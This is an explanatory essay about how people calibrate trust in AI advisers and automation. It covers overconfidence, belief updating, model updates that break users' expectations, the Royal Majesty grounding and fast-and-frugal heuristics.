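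In the first round, the eight participants each let through an average of 2.4 wrong labels with the self-assessing classifier and 4.8 with the other. They also took over needlessly 4.1 times instead of 9.4. Each session contained about 40 right labels and 10 wrong ones, so they overruled about 10% of right labels instead of 23%, and accepted 24% of wrong ones instead of 48%. Better resolution should produce this improvement on both kinds of advice. It also saved effort, because participants labelled about 12 images per session instead of 15. Their trust was about 34% higher with the self-assessing classifier, although the two classifiers were equally accurate.

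A second round with eight more people gave similar results, but all 16 were engineers and scientists at the researchers' own laboratory. The images clearly showed things such as cats and ships, which people can label almost perfectly. An analyst who takes over from a detector may be wrong about a camouflaged launcher, so well-timed requests for her help would improve the results less. Warmsley and colleagues also warn that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially in unfamiliar situations.

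Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them answer before they see the advice. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but demands more effort. Rejecting all advice would also reduce over-reliance, so it matters just as much whether people still accept correct advice. The re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed suggests that answering first may not help people decide when to follow an AI.

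If the analyst needs 30 seconds to judge an image herself, judging 100 images before she sees the detector's labels takes 50 minutes. Doing this only for the 20 images that the detector flags for her review takes 10 minutes, but she will then probably miss the detector's high-confidence errors.

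## How overconfidence in one's own model harms performance

An analyst who reviews only the images that her detector flags assumes that all its errors will be among them. If she is wrong, she may not find out for a long time, because she skips the images that would show the detector's other errors.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence can mean rating the machine too highly, rating oneself too highly, or being too certain of one's mental model.

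An analyst who overrates the detector follows it even when her own judgement is better, as with the cloudy images in the earlier example.

An analyst who rates herself too highly overrules the detector where it is better. Let d be the detector's accuracy and h hers. If the two make their mistakes independently and choose between two answers, the chance that the detector is right when they disagree is:

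d(1 − h) / [d(1 − h) + (1 − d)h]

On clear images, the detector is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%. When they disagree, the detector has a 69% chance of being right, so she should accept its answer. If she thinks she is right 95% of the time, she will estimate that chance at 32% and keep her own answer. Over 50 clear images, she then gets 40 right instead of 45.

Being too certain, or overprecise, can lead to either too much trust in a machine or too little. One analyst may be sure that the detector handles clear images well, and another that it fails on cloudy ones. If an update reverses both facts, the first analyst will still trust the detector on clear images when she shouldn't, and the second will still distrust it on cloudy ones when she should trust it. This can happen even if neither analyst overrates the machine or herself.

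### How certainty slows learning

Someone who is sure of her model sees little point in checking it, so she can miss a change in the machine. When she sees a result that conflicts with her model, she revises the model less than a less confident person would and may blame the result on bad luck.

She may also discount the detector's answers when they differ from hers. Suppose she never learns the true answers and treats her own as correct. She and the detector agree on 37 of every 50 clear images, so she will conclude that it is right 74% of the time, when it is actually right 90%. She will then see each disagreement as the detector's error and think she was right to overrule it.

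An invented example shows how much slow revision can harm performance. An update cuts the detector's accuracy on clear images from 90% to 55%, and nobody tells Mara and Tess, the two analysts who use it. Each is right on 80% of clear images without the detector, so both should stop following it on those images. Both still expect it to be right 90% of the time, but Tess is more certain of this, with a Beta(180, 20) belief compared with Mara's Beta(18, 2).

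A Beta distribution describes how likely someone thinks each possible accuracy of the detector is. Its two numbers work like counts of right and wrong answers already seen. Each new right answer adds one to the first number, and each new wrong answer adds one to the second. The expected accuracy is the first number divided by the total, which is 18/20 for Mara and 180/200 for Tess. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) calls the total the belief's "stickiness", because with a larger total, each new result changes the expected accuracy less.

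On the expected run of results, the detector gives 0.55n right answers in n cases after the update. Mara stops following it when her expected accuracy falls to her own 80%:

(18 + 0.55n) / (20 + n) = 0.80, so n = 8

For Tess, the same calculation with 180 and 200 gives n = 80. Each of them gets 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 fewer right answers per case by following the detector.

| | Mara, Beta(18, 2) | Tess, Beta(180, 20) |
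|---|---|---|
| Cases before she stops following | 8 | 80 |
| Extra errors | 2 | 20 |
| Cases if she checks one outcome in five | 40 | 400 |
| Extra errors if she checks one outcome in five | 10 | 100 |

In real life, chance would make these numbers somewhat larger or smaller. If s is the stickiness, m the accuracy she expects, c her own accuracy and q the share of outcomes she checks, the expected cost is:

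extra errors = s(m − c) / q

The detector's new accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. If the update had cut accuracy only to 75%, each case would have done a fifth as much damage, but Tess would have needed five times as many cases to notice the decline. A small decline can therefore do as much total damage as a large one if she uses the detector for long enough.

Tess's certainty before the update is reasonable if she really has seen 200 results. It becomes unreasonable only because those results came from a different version of the program. If someone had told her about the update, she could have kept expecting 90% but cut her counts to 18 and 2, and she would have made 2 extra errors instead of 20. If she had seen only 20 results but felt as sure as if she had seen 200, she would have been overprecise from the start.

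The same arithmetic applies to distrust. Suppose an update raises the detector's accuracy on cloudy images from 60% to 90%. An analyst with a Beta(12, 8) belief about that accuracy starts following the detector on those images after 40 cases, and by then has made 4 more errors than if she had followed it from the start. With a Beta(120, 80) belief, she needs 400 cases and makes 40 more errors. These numbers are optimistic because they assume she learns whether the detector was right in every case, and people who overrule a machine often see no reason to check.

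### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also become too certain without seeing many results, because they mistake familiarity for understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. They taught participants a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and asked them to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. Participants wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these things work. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

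Participants rated their understanding higher before they wrote the explanations than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so this was more than a general tendency to boast. Researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. They had suspected that feeling powerful would make it worse. Power made people more confident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion.

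One explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves. Similarly, an analyst who uses a detector fluently could feel that she understands how it works when she knows only how to operate it.

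Rozenblit and Keil measured what people thought they understood, not how they relied on a device. An analyst who does understand a detector's mechanism may still not know where it errs, as the experiment with the writing assistant suggested. The studies support the more modest conclusion that feeling one understands something is weak evidence of understanding it.

They also suggest that, before relying on her theory about shadows, the analyst could quickly test her understanding by writing down step by step why a shadow should produce a false alarm. Explaining something unrelated might also work, since *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that this exposes the illusion too. The exercise would lower her certainty, but she would still need to check results to find out whether the theory was true.

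*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as people get answers more easily from AI systems, because people may believe they know whatever they can readily look up. They may also mistake a shallow answer for a deep one.

### Self-confidence and reliance

People who are poor at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether this overestimation keeps people from relying on an AI that could help them. The 249 participants answered two batches of six logic questions, each with four options. They answered each question alone, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. By design, the AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

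Participants who overestimated their score relied on the AI significantly less than others did. He et al. conclude that inflated self-assessment leads to under-reliance. That is plausible, but under-reliance could also produce the measured overestimation, because they subtracted a participant's actual score from her estimate, and the actual score already included the effect of the advice. Suppose two people both guess that they got four questions right. One took the AI's good advice and did get four. The other ignored it and got two, so she counts as overestimating herself, although the two were equally confident.

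Some of the Dunning–Kruger effect may also be a statistical artefact. People who score very badly on one test have often been unlucky, so their estimates tend to be higher than their scores even if they judge their own ability fairly. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, researchers still disagree about how much of the effect this explains.

He et al. also tried to correct people's self-assessment. Between the batches, half of the participants worked through four questions with feedback that gave the right answer and explained why their own choice was wrong. Self-assessment became more accurate both among those who had overestimated themselves and among those who had underestimated themselves. The overestimators then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The underestimators relied on it significantly less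 appropriately and scored significantly lower than before.

He and colleagues suggest that the feedback gave these people an illusion of being better than the AI. The choice of practice questions may have contributed, because the AI was right on only two of the four, so participants could also have learned to expect too little of it. People decide whether to follow the machine by comparing their opinion of it with their opinion of themselves, so correcting only one of these opinions can make the comparison less accurate.

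Biswas and colleagues show more clearly how people's opinions of an AI and of their own ability combine. They gave each of 240 participants ten problems in checking sentences for grammatical errors, ten in planning one-day trips and ten in answering questions about pictures. For each problem, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let an AI answer. They then saw the right answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time and their own ability. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar problems, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions.

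At the same level of self-confidence, participants had about 21% higher odds of handing the problem to the AI when they thought it was ten percentage points more accurate. When they thought the AI equally accurate but were ten points more confident in themselves, the odds were about 14% lower. In an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues, cited by He et al., people who considered themselves familiar with the task trusted an assistant more but relied on it less.

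### How people revise their beliefs about an AI

Biswas and colleagues could also measure how sticky people's beliefs were. At the start of each task, they asked participants how accurate they would think the AI if its next answer were right, and how accurate if it were wrong. From these replies they worked out a Beta belief for each person, and from that the size of the revision that each later result should cause:

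revision = (f − m) / (s + t)

Here f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the accuracy that the Beta calculation gave before this result, s is the stickiness, and t is the number of results so far, including this one. A first wrong answer would lower Mara's expectation by 4.3 percentage points and Tess's by less than half a point.

Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about 52% of the revision given by this formula. The formula already accounts for each person's tendency to stick to their beliefs, so participants changed their minds less than their replies to the hypothetical questions implied. Many of those replies failed the researchers' quality checks, and the main estimate uses fewer than half of the 7,200 trials. With less strict checks, the estimate was between 47% and 49%.

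If Mara and Tess also moved only half as far as the Beta calculation prescribes, Mara would need about 27 cases instead of 8 to stop following the detector, and Tess about 267 instead of 80. Mara would make about 7 extra errors and Tess about 67. The experiment had only ten problems per task, so people may behave differently over hundreds. Biswas and colleagues suggest that participants paid attention to only some of the results or stayed anchored to their first impression, but excessive certainty would produce the same pattern in these data.

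Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks. For every ten points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, her first estimate in the next was about three points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions expecting 90% accuracy would therefore start the travel plans about 18 points more optimistic than someone who finished the grammar problems expecting 30%, although the AI was right on 60% of travel plans in either case. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little harsh, since people who know that one system does all three tasks have some reason to expect a good system to be good at several of them, although this inference misled people in the experiment.

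*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also found fairly muted reactions to errors. In the experiment, 577 people saw an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five had failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. Someone who cared only about expected earnings would bid 27 cents if she thought she had a 54% chance of success, and 21 cents if she thought it was 42%. The success rate that participants had seen fell by 40 points, from 90% to 50%, while the chance implied by their bids fell by only 12. Some of this gap probably reflects participants' caution with money and doubts about their ability to write a good prompt.

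Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because failures on simple diagrams are more surprising. The bids after the two kinds of failure were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers propose that people can accept a machine with odd weaknesses if they see clearly what those weaknesses are. They define clarity as how certain a person is about the tool's abilities, so clarity protects people only when their certainty is justified.

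### Updates that break users' expectations

An update that makes a machine more accurate can still harm a team whose members rely on its old pattern of errors. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on the elderly. Because she still trusts the AI on these patients, she follows its wrong predictions.

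They tested this with Marvin, the AI from the simulated assembly line. Online workers judged 150 objects, and after the 75th an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update introduced no new errors. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for instance, it now failed only on small ones. For others, it introduced errors on objects that Marvin had judged correctly before. These workers performed worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, while the first group improved.

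A few surprises could hurt performance so much because of how workers were paid. A worker with a perfect mental model could gain only about 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 objects, and accepting one wrong verdict cost 16 cents.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves old successes with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

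Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on re-offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, so a score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The larger training sets produced better classifiers, but the scores ranged only from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version gets wrong 60% of the cases the old version got right. These were simple classifiers from 2019, and going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a much bigger change than most updates. Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors when they retrain, and in this study a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly.

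The satellite detector example can show how an average misleads. Suppose the update that cuts the detector's accuracy on clear images to 55% also raises its accuracy on cloudy ones from 60% to 97%. Over 50 images of each kind, its average accuracy rises from 75% to 76%, so its developer could truthfully announce an improvement. An analyst who keeps her old mental model still follows the detector on clear images and relies on her own judgment on cloudy ones, so her score falls from 85 correct answers out of 100 to about 67. If she instead judged the clear images herself and followed the detector on the cloudy ones, she would get about 88.

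### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), finds that the crew failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, ten hours longer than in Lee and See's summary.

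The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston on an autopilot that took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, without allowing for wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second in the chart room behind the bridge and showed the small letters "DR" and "SOL" on its screen. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. Wind and sea pushed the ship slowly westward while the map on the bridge showed it on course.

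The officers had a mental model of how the GPS failed. They knew about "chopping", in which a weak signal made the map jump about and usually set off a loud alarm. On this voyage the map was steady and the alarm silent, so their model gave them no reason to doubt the position. But the alarm sounded only if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. After the cable came loose, both positions were calculated by dead reckoning from the same heading and speed, so they agreed while the ship drifted.

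The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but this check also depended on the GPS because they copied the coordinates from its receiver. A separate system, Loran-C, used signals from radio stations on land and gave the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately compared them, a check that should have exposed the error.

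As the ship approached land, evidence against the officers' belief accumulated. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably another one about 15 miles away. He could not see the buoy in the glare of the setting sun, but he told the captain that the ship had passed it and did not mention that he hadn't seen it.

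The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged each report but did nothing. The red lights were on Nantucket and aren't normally visible from the traffic lanes.

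His explanation for the missing buoy is a clear case of discounted disagreement, since he treated evidence against his model as a radar fault. The captain was satisfied because the map showed the ship on course and his officers had reported both buoys. The captain and his officers had such similar expectations that none of them gave the others a reason to check.

The NTSB suggests that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. If so, they were relying, like Tess, on many results from before the cable came loose. The second officer had less excuse for his certainty, because he had joined the ship only that May and trained on the job for three weeks, probably with very little experience of malfunctions.

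Besides overconfidence, the NTSB blames the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. A depth alarm that the crew normally set to 3 metres was set to 0, which made it useless. At the usual setting, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Some of the officers' conduct could also reflect inattention more than overconfidence. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that never seemed to fail.

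### When confidence pays

Checking takes time, and most checks of a good machine find nothing. Suppose each check takes one minute, and the detector judges 10,000 clear images between one harmful update and the next. Checking every outcome then takes 8,000 minutes more than checking one in five. For Mara, this extra work prevents 8 errors, or one per 1,000 minutes, and in many jobs she would be right to refuse it. For Tess, it prevents 80, or one per 100 minutes. A team gains more from extra checks when the person making them is more certain, but she is also less inclined to make them.

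Certainty also keeps people from abandoning a good machine too soon. A detector that is right 90% of the time still gets about one image in ten wrong. After a single error, an analyst with a Beta(1.8, 0.2) belief would lower her expected accuracy for the detector from 90% to 60% and stop following it. Mara would still expect 86%, and Tess almost 90%. Biswas and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible errors make people reluctant to use a program that outperforms them. Such people would benefit from beliefs that change less after each error.

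In the game with Marvin, a worker who computed every answer herself earned nothing, while one who knew Marvin's original errors and accepted its other answers averaged 3.2 cents per object. The second worker's confidence raised her earnings because she had learned the errors from immediate feedback and because they followed a fixed rule. Her confidence no longer helped once the update changed that rule.

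Confidence is a reasonable way to save effort when a person has seen many results from the current version of the machine on the kind of case she now faces, and when an error would do little harm or someone else will catch it. An alarm can justify fewer checks if it really is independent. In the open ocean, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have compared their two positioning systems once a watch with little effort. Near Nantucket's shoals, where a mistake could wreck the ship, checking the Loran-C would have taken a few seconds.

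## What fast-and-frugal heuristics are and when they work

A fast-and-frugal heuristic is a decision rule that uses few cues and little computation and ignores other information. For example, an officer on the *Royal Majesty* who compared the GPS position with the Loran-C position would have used two readings and ignored almost everything else he knew about navigation. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, argues that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) contrasts this with the traditional view of heuristics as second-best solutions that save effort at the expense of accuracy. If Gigerenzer is right, a person who judges a machine by a few signs may lose less accuracy than one would expect.

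### Risk and uncertainty

Gigerenzer's claim is about uncertainty, which he distinguishes from risk. Someone facing a risk knows every possible outcome and its probability, as a roulette player does. She can calculate the best bet, and ignoring some of the numbers can't improve it. Under uncertainty, she doesn't know all the outcomes or their probabilities, and has to estimate what she can from a limited number of past cases.

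*A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) takes a similar distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage, who called these situations small and large worlds. Savage helped found modern Bayesian decision theory, but did not think people could use its methods to make decisions in a large world.

Gigerenzer and Todd, in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, illustrate the difficulty of maximising expected utility with notes Charles Darwin made on whether to marry. Darwin would have had to list every consequence of marrying, multiply the value of each by its probability, add up the results, and do the same for staying single. Deciding to stop once further thought wasn't worth the time would not have spared him the trouble, because he would first have had to estimate what further thought might reveal. Darwin wrote down a few points on each side, concluded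 "Marry – Marry – Marry Q. E. D", and married the next year.

A simple rule can do well in a large world. *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) describes how Allan Lichtman predicts American presidential elections from 13 true-or-false statements, mostly about the record of the party in power. If at least eight favour that party, he predicts that it will win. He was right in nine of the ten elections from 1984 to 2020, including Donald Trump's victory in 2016. But ten elections is a small sample, and some, such as 1984, were easy to call. In 2024 he wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win.

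### Four heuristics

People can use the recognition heuristic to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants:

1. If you recognise only one of them, choose it.
2. If you recognise neither, guess.
3. If you recognise both, use another rule.

The recognition heuristic works only if the things people recognise tend to score higher on whatever is being judged. This is true of city size, because we hear more about large cities. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* that over 90% of participants in their experiments chose in line with the rule, even after learning facts about the recognised cities that should have changed their minds.

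Someone who uses this rule can get more answers right by knowing less. Suppose she recognises 5 of 10 cities. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 contain one city she recognises, 10 contain two and 10 contain none. If choosing the recognised city is right 80% of the time, using her other knowledge 60% and guessing 50%, she can expect 20 + 6 + 5 = 31 right answers. A person who recognises all ten cities must use her other knowledge on every pair, so at 60% she can expect only 27.

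Take-the-best is a rule for comparing two things that one recognises:

1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If the two differ on it, stop. Otherwise go to the next cue.
3. Choose the one that this cue favours. If no cue separates them, guess.

A cue's validity *v* is how often it gives the right answer when it separates a pair, where *C* is the number of correct inferences and *W* the number of wrong ones:

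v = C / (C + W)

Tallying ignores the order of the cues. A person counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with more. Lichtman's rule applies tallying to a single case, with a threshold of eight cues.

The table applies both rules to the question of which of two cities has more homeless people per inhabitant. The cues and the values for New York and Chicago come from *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008). Ashby and Brill are invented cities. A 1 means the cue points to more homelessness.

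| Cue, from highest validity to lowest | New York | Chicago | Ashby | Brill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A person using take-the-best looks first at rent control, which has a validity of 90%. Ashby has rent control and Brill does not, so the person chooses Ashby without looking at the other five cues. A person using tallying counts the cues in favor of each and chooses Brill, by four to three.

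This section includes invented cities because the two rules rarely disagree on the real ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues also give values for Los Angeles and New Orleans, and the two rules give the same answer for all six pairs of the four real cities. Five of these answers are right, but both rules wrongly rank New York above Chicago, which had 6,618 homeless people per million compared with New York's 5,024.

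A person uses a fast-and-frugal tree to sort a case into one of two categories by asking yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. At each question except the last, one answer classifies the case and the other leads to the next question. At the last question, both answers classify the case, so a tree with *m* questions has *m* + 1 exits.

### Why ignoring information can help

A prediction rule has to learn something from past cases, such as the order or the weights of its cues. Suppose that researchers fit the same rule to many different samples of past cases, and then use each fitted version to predict a new value *y*. The expected squared error of the prediction ŷ has three parts:

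E[(y − ŷ)²] = (E[ŷ] − f)² + E[(ŷ − E[ŷ])²] + σ²

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Here *f* is the value a perfect model would predict. Bias is the gap between the rule's average prediction and *f*. Variance is how much the rule's predictions vary from one sample to another. Noise is the error that remains even with a perfect model.

For example, let *f* be 20. A simple rule predicts 18 on average, with a variance of 1, and a complex formula predicts 20 on average, with a variance of 9. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the simple rule's error is 2² + 1 = 5 and the formula's is 0 + 9 = 9. With four times as many past cases, the variances would typically fall to about a quarter. The errors would then be 4.25 and 2.25, and the formula would be better. (The parts don't add up so neatly when a prediction is simply right or wrong, but a rule that depends too closely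 on its sample has the same trouble there.)

Take-the-best needs only the direction of each cue and the order of the cues by validity. A more sophisticated order could also account for how the cues overlap. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a test of this on 83 German cities with nine cues, using half the cities for learning and half for prediction. The order that worked best on the first half did worse on the second half than the simple validity order.

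### The contest with multiple regression

Multiple regression is a standard statistical method that gives each cue the weight that best fits the known cases, then adds up the weighted cues. In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it with simple rules on 20 real data sets, which covered house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and other subjects. The data sets contained between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

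| Rule | Cues used | Right answers on known cases (fit) | Right answers on new cases (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (take-the-best with cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the data best, but its accuracy fell nine points when it had to predict, while take-the-best's fell four. The drop can be much larger on a single data set. In *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, Collins reports that for school drop-out rates, regression fell from 72% when fitting to 54% when predicting, barely better than guessing, while take-the-best fell from 65% to 60%.

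The methods differ little in average accuracy. Even a person who takes cues in random order gets 65% right, so most of the advantage over guessing comes from knowing which way each cue points. The researchers also seem to have put regression at a disadvantage by reducing many measurements to "above the median" or "below the median", which suits the heuristics but discards detail that regression could have used. Still, the result refutes the idea that a rule must be less accurate if it ignores most of the cues.

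### Ecological rationality

Ecological rationality is the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which a person uses it. Researchers have worked out some of the conditions for take-the-best. It always gives the same answer as a weighted sum of yes-or-no cues if each weight is larger than all the later weights together:

wⱼ > Σₖ﹥ⱼ wₖ

Suppose the six cues in the table have weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Ashby scores 32 + 4 + 1 = 37 and Brill scores 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30, so Ashby wins, as it does under take-the-best. The later cues can never outweigh the first, because their weights add up to only 31. If all six weights are equal, the weighted sum is equivalent to tallying, and Brill wins.

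Only 4 of the 20 data sets had such steeply falling weights. But take-the-best can agree with a weighted sum on a particular pair for other reasons, such as when one option is at least as good on every cue and better on one. Wang and colleagues describe a 2013 analysis in which Özgür Şimşek examined 51 data sets. In half of them, at least one such condition held for more than 90% of the pairs. This helps explain why the margins in the contest were small, since two rules can differ in accuracy only on pairs where they disagree.

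Take-the-best also does comparatively well when cues overlap, because the later cues add little. Tallying does better when there are many cues of similar quality, because errors in some can be offset by others. Take-the-best had its largest advantage over regression when there were few past cases per cue, but regression overtakes it with enough data.

### A tree for patients with chest pain

Emergency doctors must decide whether a patient with severe chest pain needs the coronary care unit or a regular bed. In *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) tried to improve these decisions at a 100-bed rural hospital by giving the doctors cards with probability charts every other week. According to Hagen (1997), the instrument behind the charts uses seven clinical and electrocardiogram variables to calculate the probability that the patient's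 heart is short of blood.

The trial failed because the doctors began to use the unit better after hearing the instrument explained but before using the instrument in the trial. A plausible reason is that the explanation taught them which signs to look for, and they could manage without the probabilities.

Green and Mehr also developed a tree with three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, one part of the heartbeat's trace? If yes, send the patient to the unit.
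2. If not, is chest pain the chief complaint? If no, assign a regular bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of five other danger signs? If yes, send the patient to the unit, and if no, assign a regular bed.

Wang and colleagues report that the tree predicted heart attacks more accurately than the doctors' judgement or logistic regression, a version of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. In 89 cases, it would have sent every patient who needed the unit there. But a hospital that adopts the tree should expect to miss some patients, because those cases were few and were also used to build the tree.

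### Misses and false alarms

A doctor can make two kinds of mistake here. In a miss, a patient who needs the unit gets a regular bed, and in a false alarm, a patient who doesn't need the unit is sent there. Three questions in a fixed order allow four possible trees, depending on which answer ends the search at each of the first two. Luan and colleagues analysed these trees with signal-detection theory, which measures separately how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily she says "yes". They measured this readiness with *c*, which is lower for trees that send patients to the unit more readily.

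The table gives their values of *c* for the 89 cases. The last two columns show an invented example with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 need the unit. Each sign is present in 80% of the patients who need the unit and 30% of the others, and within each group the signs are independent.

| Exits at questions 1 and 2 | Who goes to the unit | *c* | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit, unit | Anyone with at least one sign | −1.47 | 1 | 591 |
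| Unit, regular (Green and Mehr's tree) | Anyone with the first sign, or with both of the others | −0.88 | 7 | 327 |
| Regular, unit | Anyone with the first sign and at least one other | −0.31 | 23 | 138 |
| Regular, regular | Only those with all three signs | 0.37 | 49 | 24 |

Luan and colleagues prove that this ranking holds whatever the cues are. Of the two middle trees, the second sends every patient with the first sign to the unit, and the third sends only patients who have that sign. The second tree therefore catches every sick patient the third one catches, and raises at least as many false alarms. For longer trees, the first question at which the exits differ settles the ranking. The tree that exits to the unit at that question sends at least as many patients there, however many later exits to the unit the other tree has.

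Which tree is best depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the invented example, the third tree is best if a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, Green and Mehr's if it is as bad as 20, and the first if it is as bad as 50. A hospital can choose among the trees this way without new data on the cues, but it has to decide how many unnecessary admissions it will accept to avoid one miss.

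### The dispute with heuristics and biases

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made heuristics famous in the 1970s as a source of systematic errors. In their best-known example, from 1983, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman explained the error by representativeness, meaning that people judged each statement's probability by how well it fit what they had read about Linda.

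Gigerenzer and his colleagues object that a label such as "representativeness" doesn't specify which cues a person looks at, when they stop looking, or how they then decide. Unlike take-the-best, it can't be programmed into a computer, so it is hard to test. They also reject logic and probability theory as the measure of good judgement. Todd and Gigerenzer hold that heuristics exist to produce useful decisions in real environments and shouldn't be condemned for giving incoherent answers to artificial puzzles.

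The first objection seems to me stronger than the second. If a person's two estimates about Linda were both accurate, they would also be coherent, so incoherence proves that at least one of them is wrong. But Gigerenzer has a point that this doesn't prove the error matters outside the laboratory. The two camps also disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that heuristics are generally useful, and Gigerenzer accepts that a heuristic fails in the wrong environment.

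### Three criticisms

Critics point out that people often don't use take-the-best. Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003) tested it under conditions meant to favour it, and many participants still paid for more cues than it requires. Its defenders reply that people adapt their strategy to the task. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rieskamp and Otto asked participants to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy from six cues. After 24 pairs, participants started getting feedback on their answers. In one group, take-the-best gave the right answer about 90% of the time, and participants' choices came to match it more often. In the other group, a weighted sum was right about 90% of the time, and participants' choices came to match take-the-best less often.

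There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. Luan and colleagues cite Mandeep Dhami's study of 342 bail hearings in London, where a tree with three questions predicted the decisions better than a linear model with 25 cues. But different rules often give the same answer, so a match between someone's choices and a heuristic doesn't prove that the person used it.

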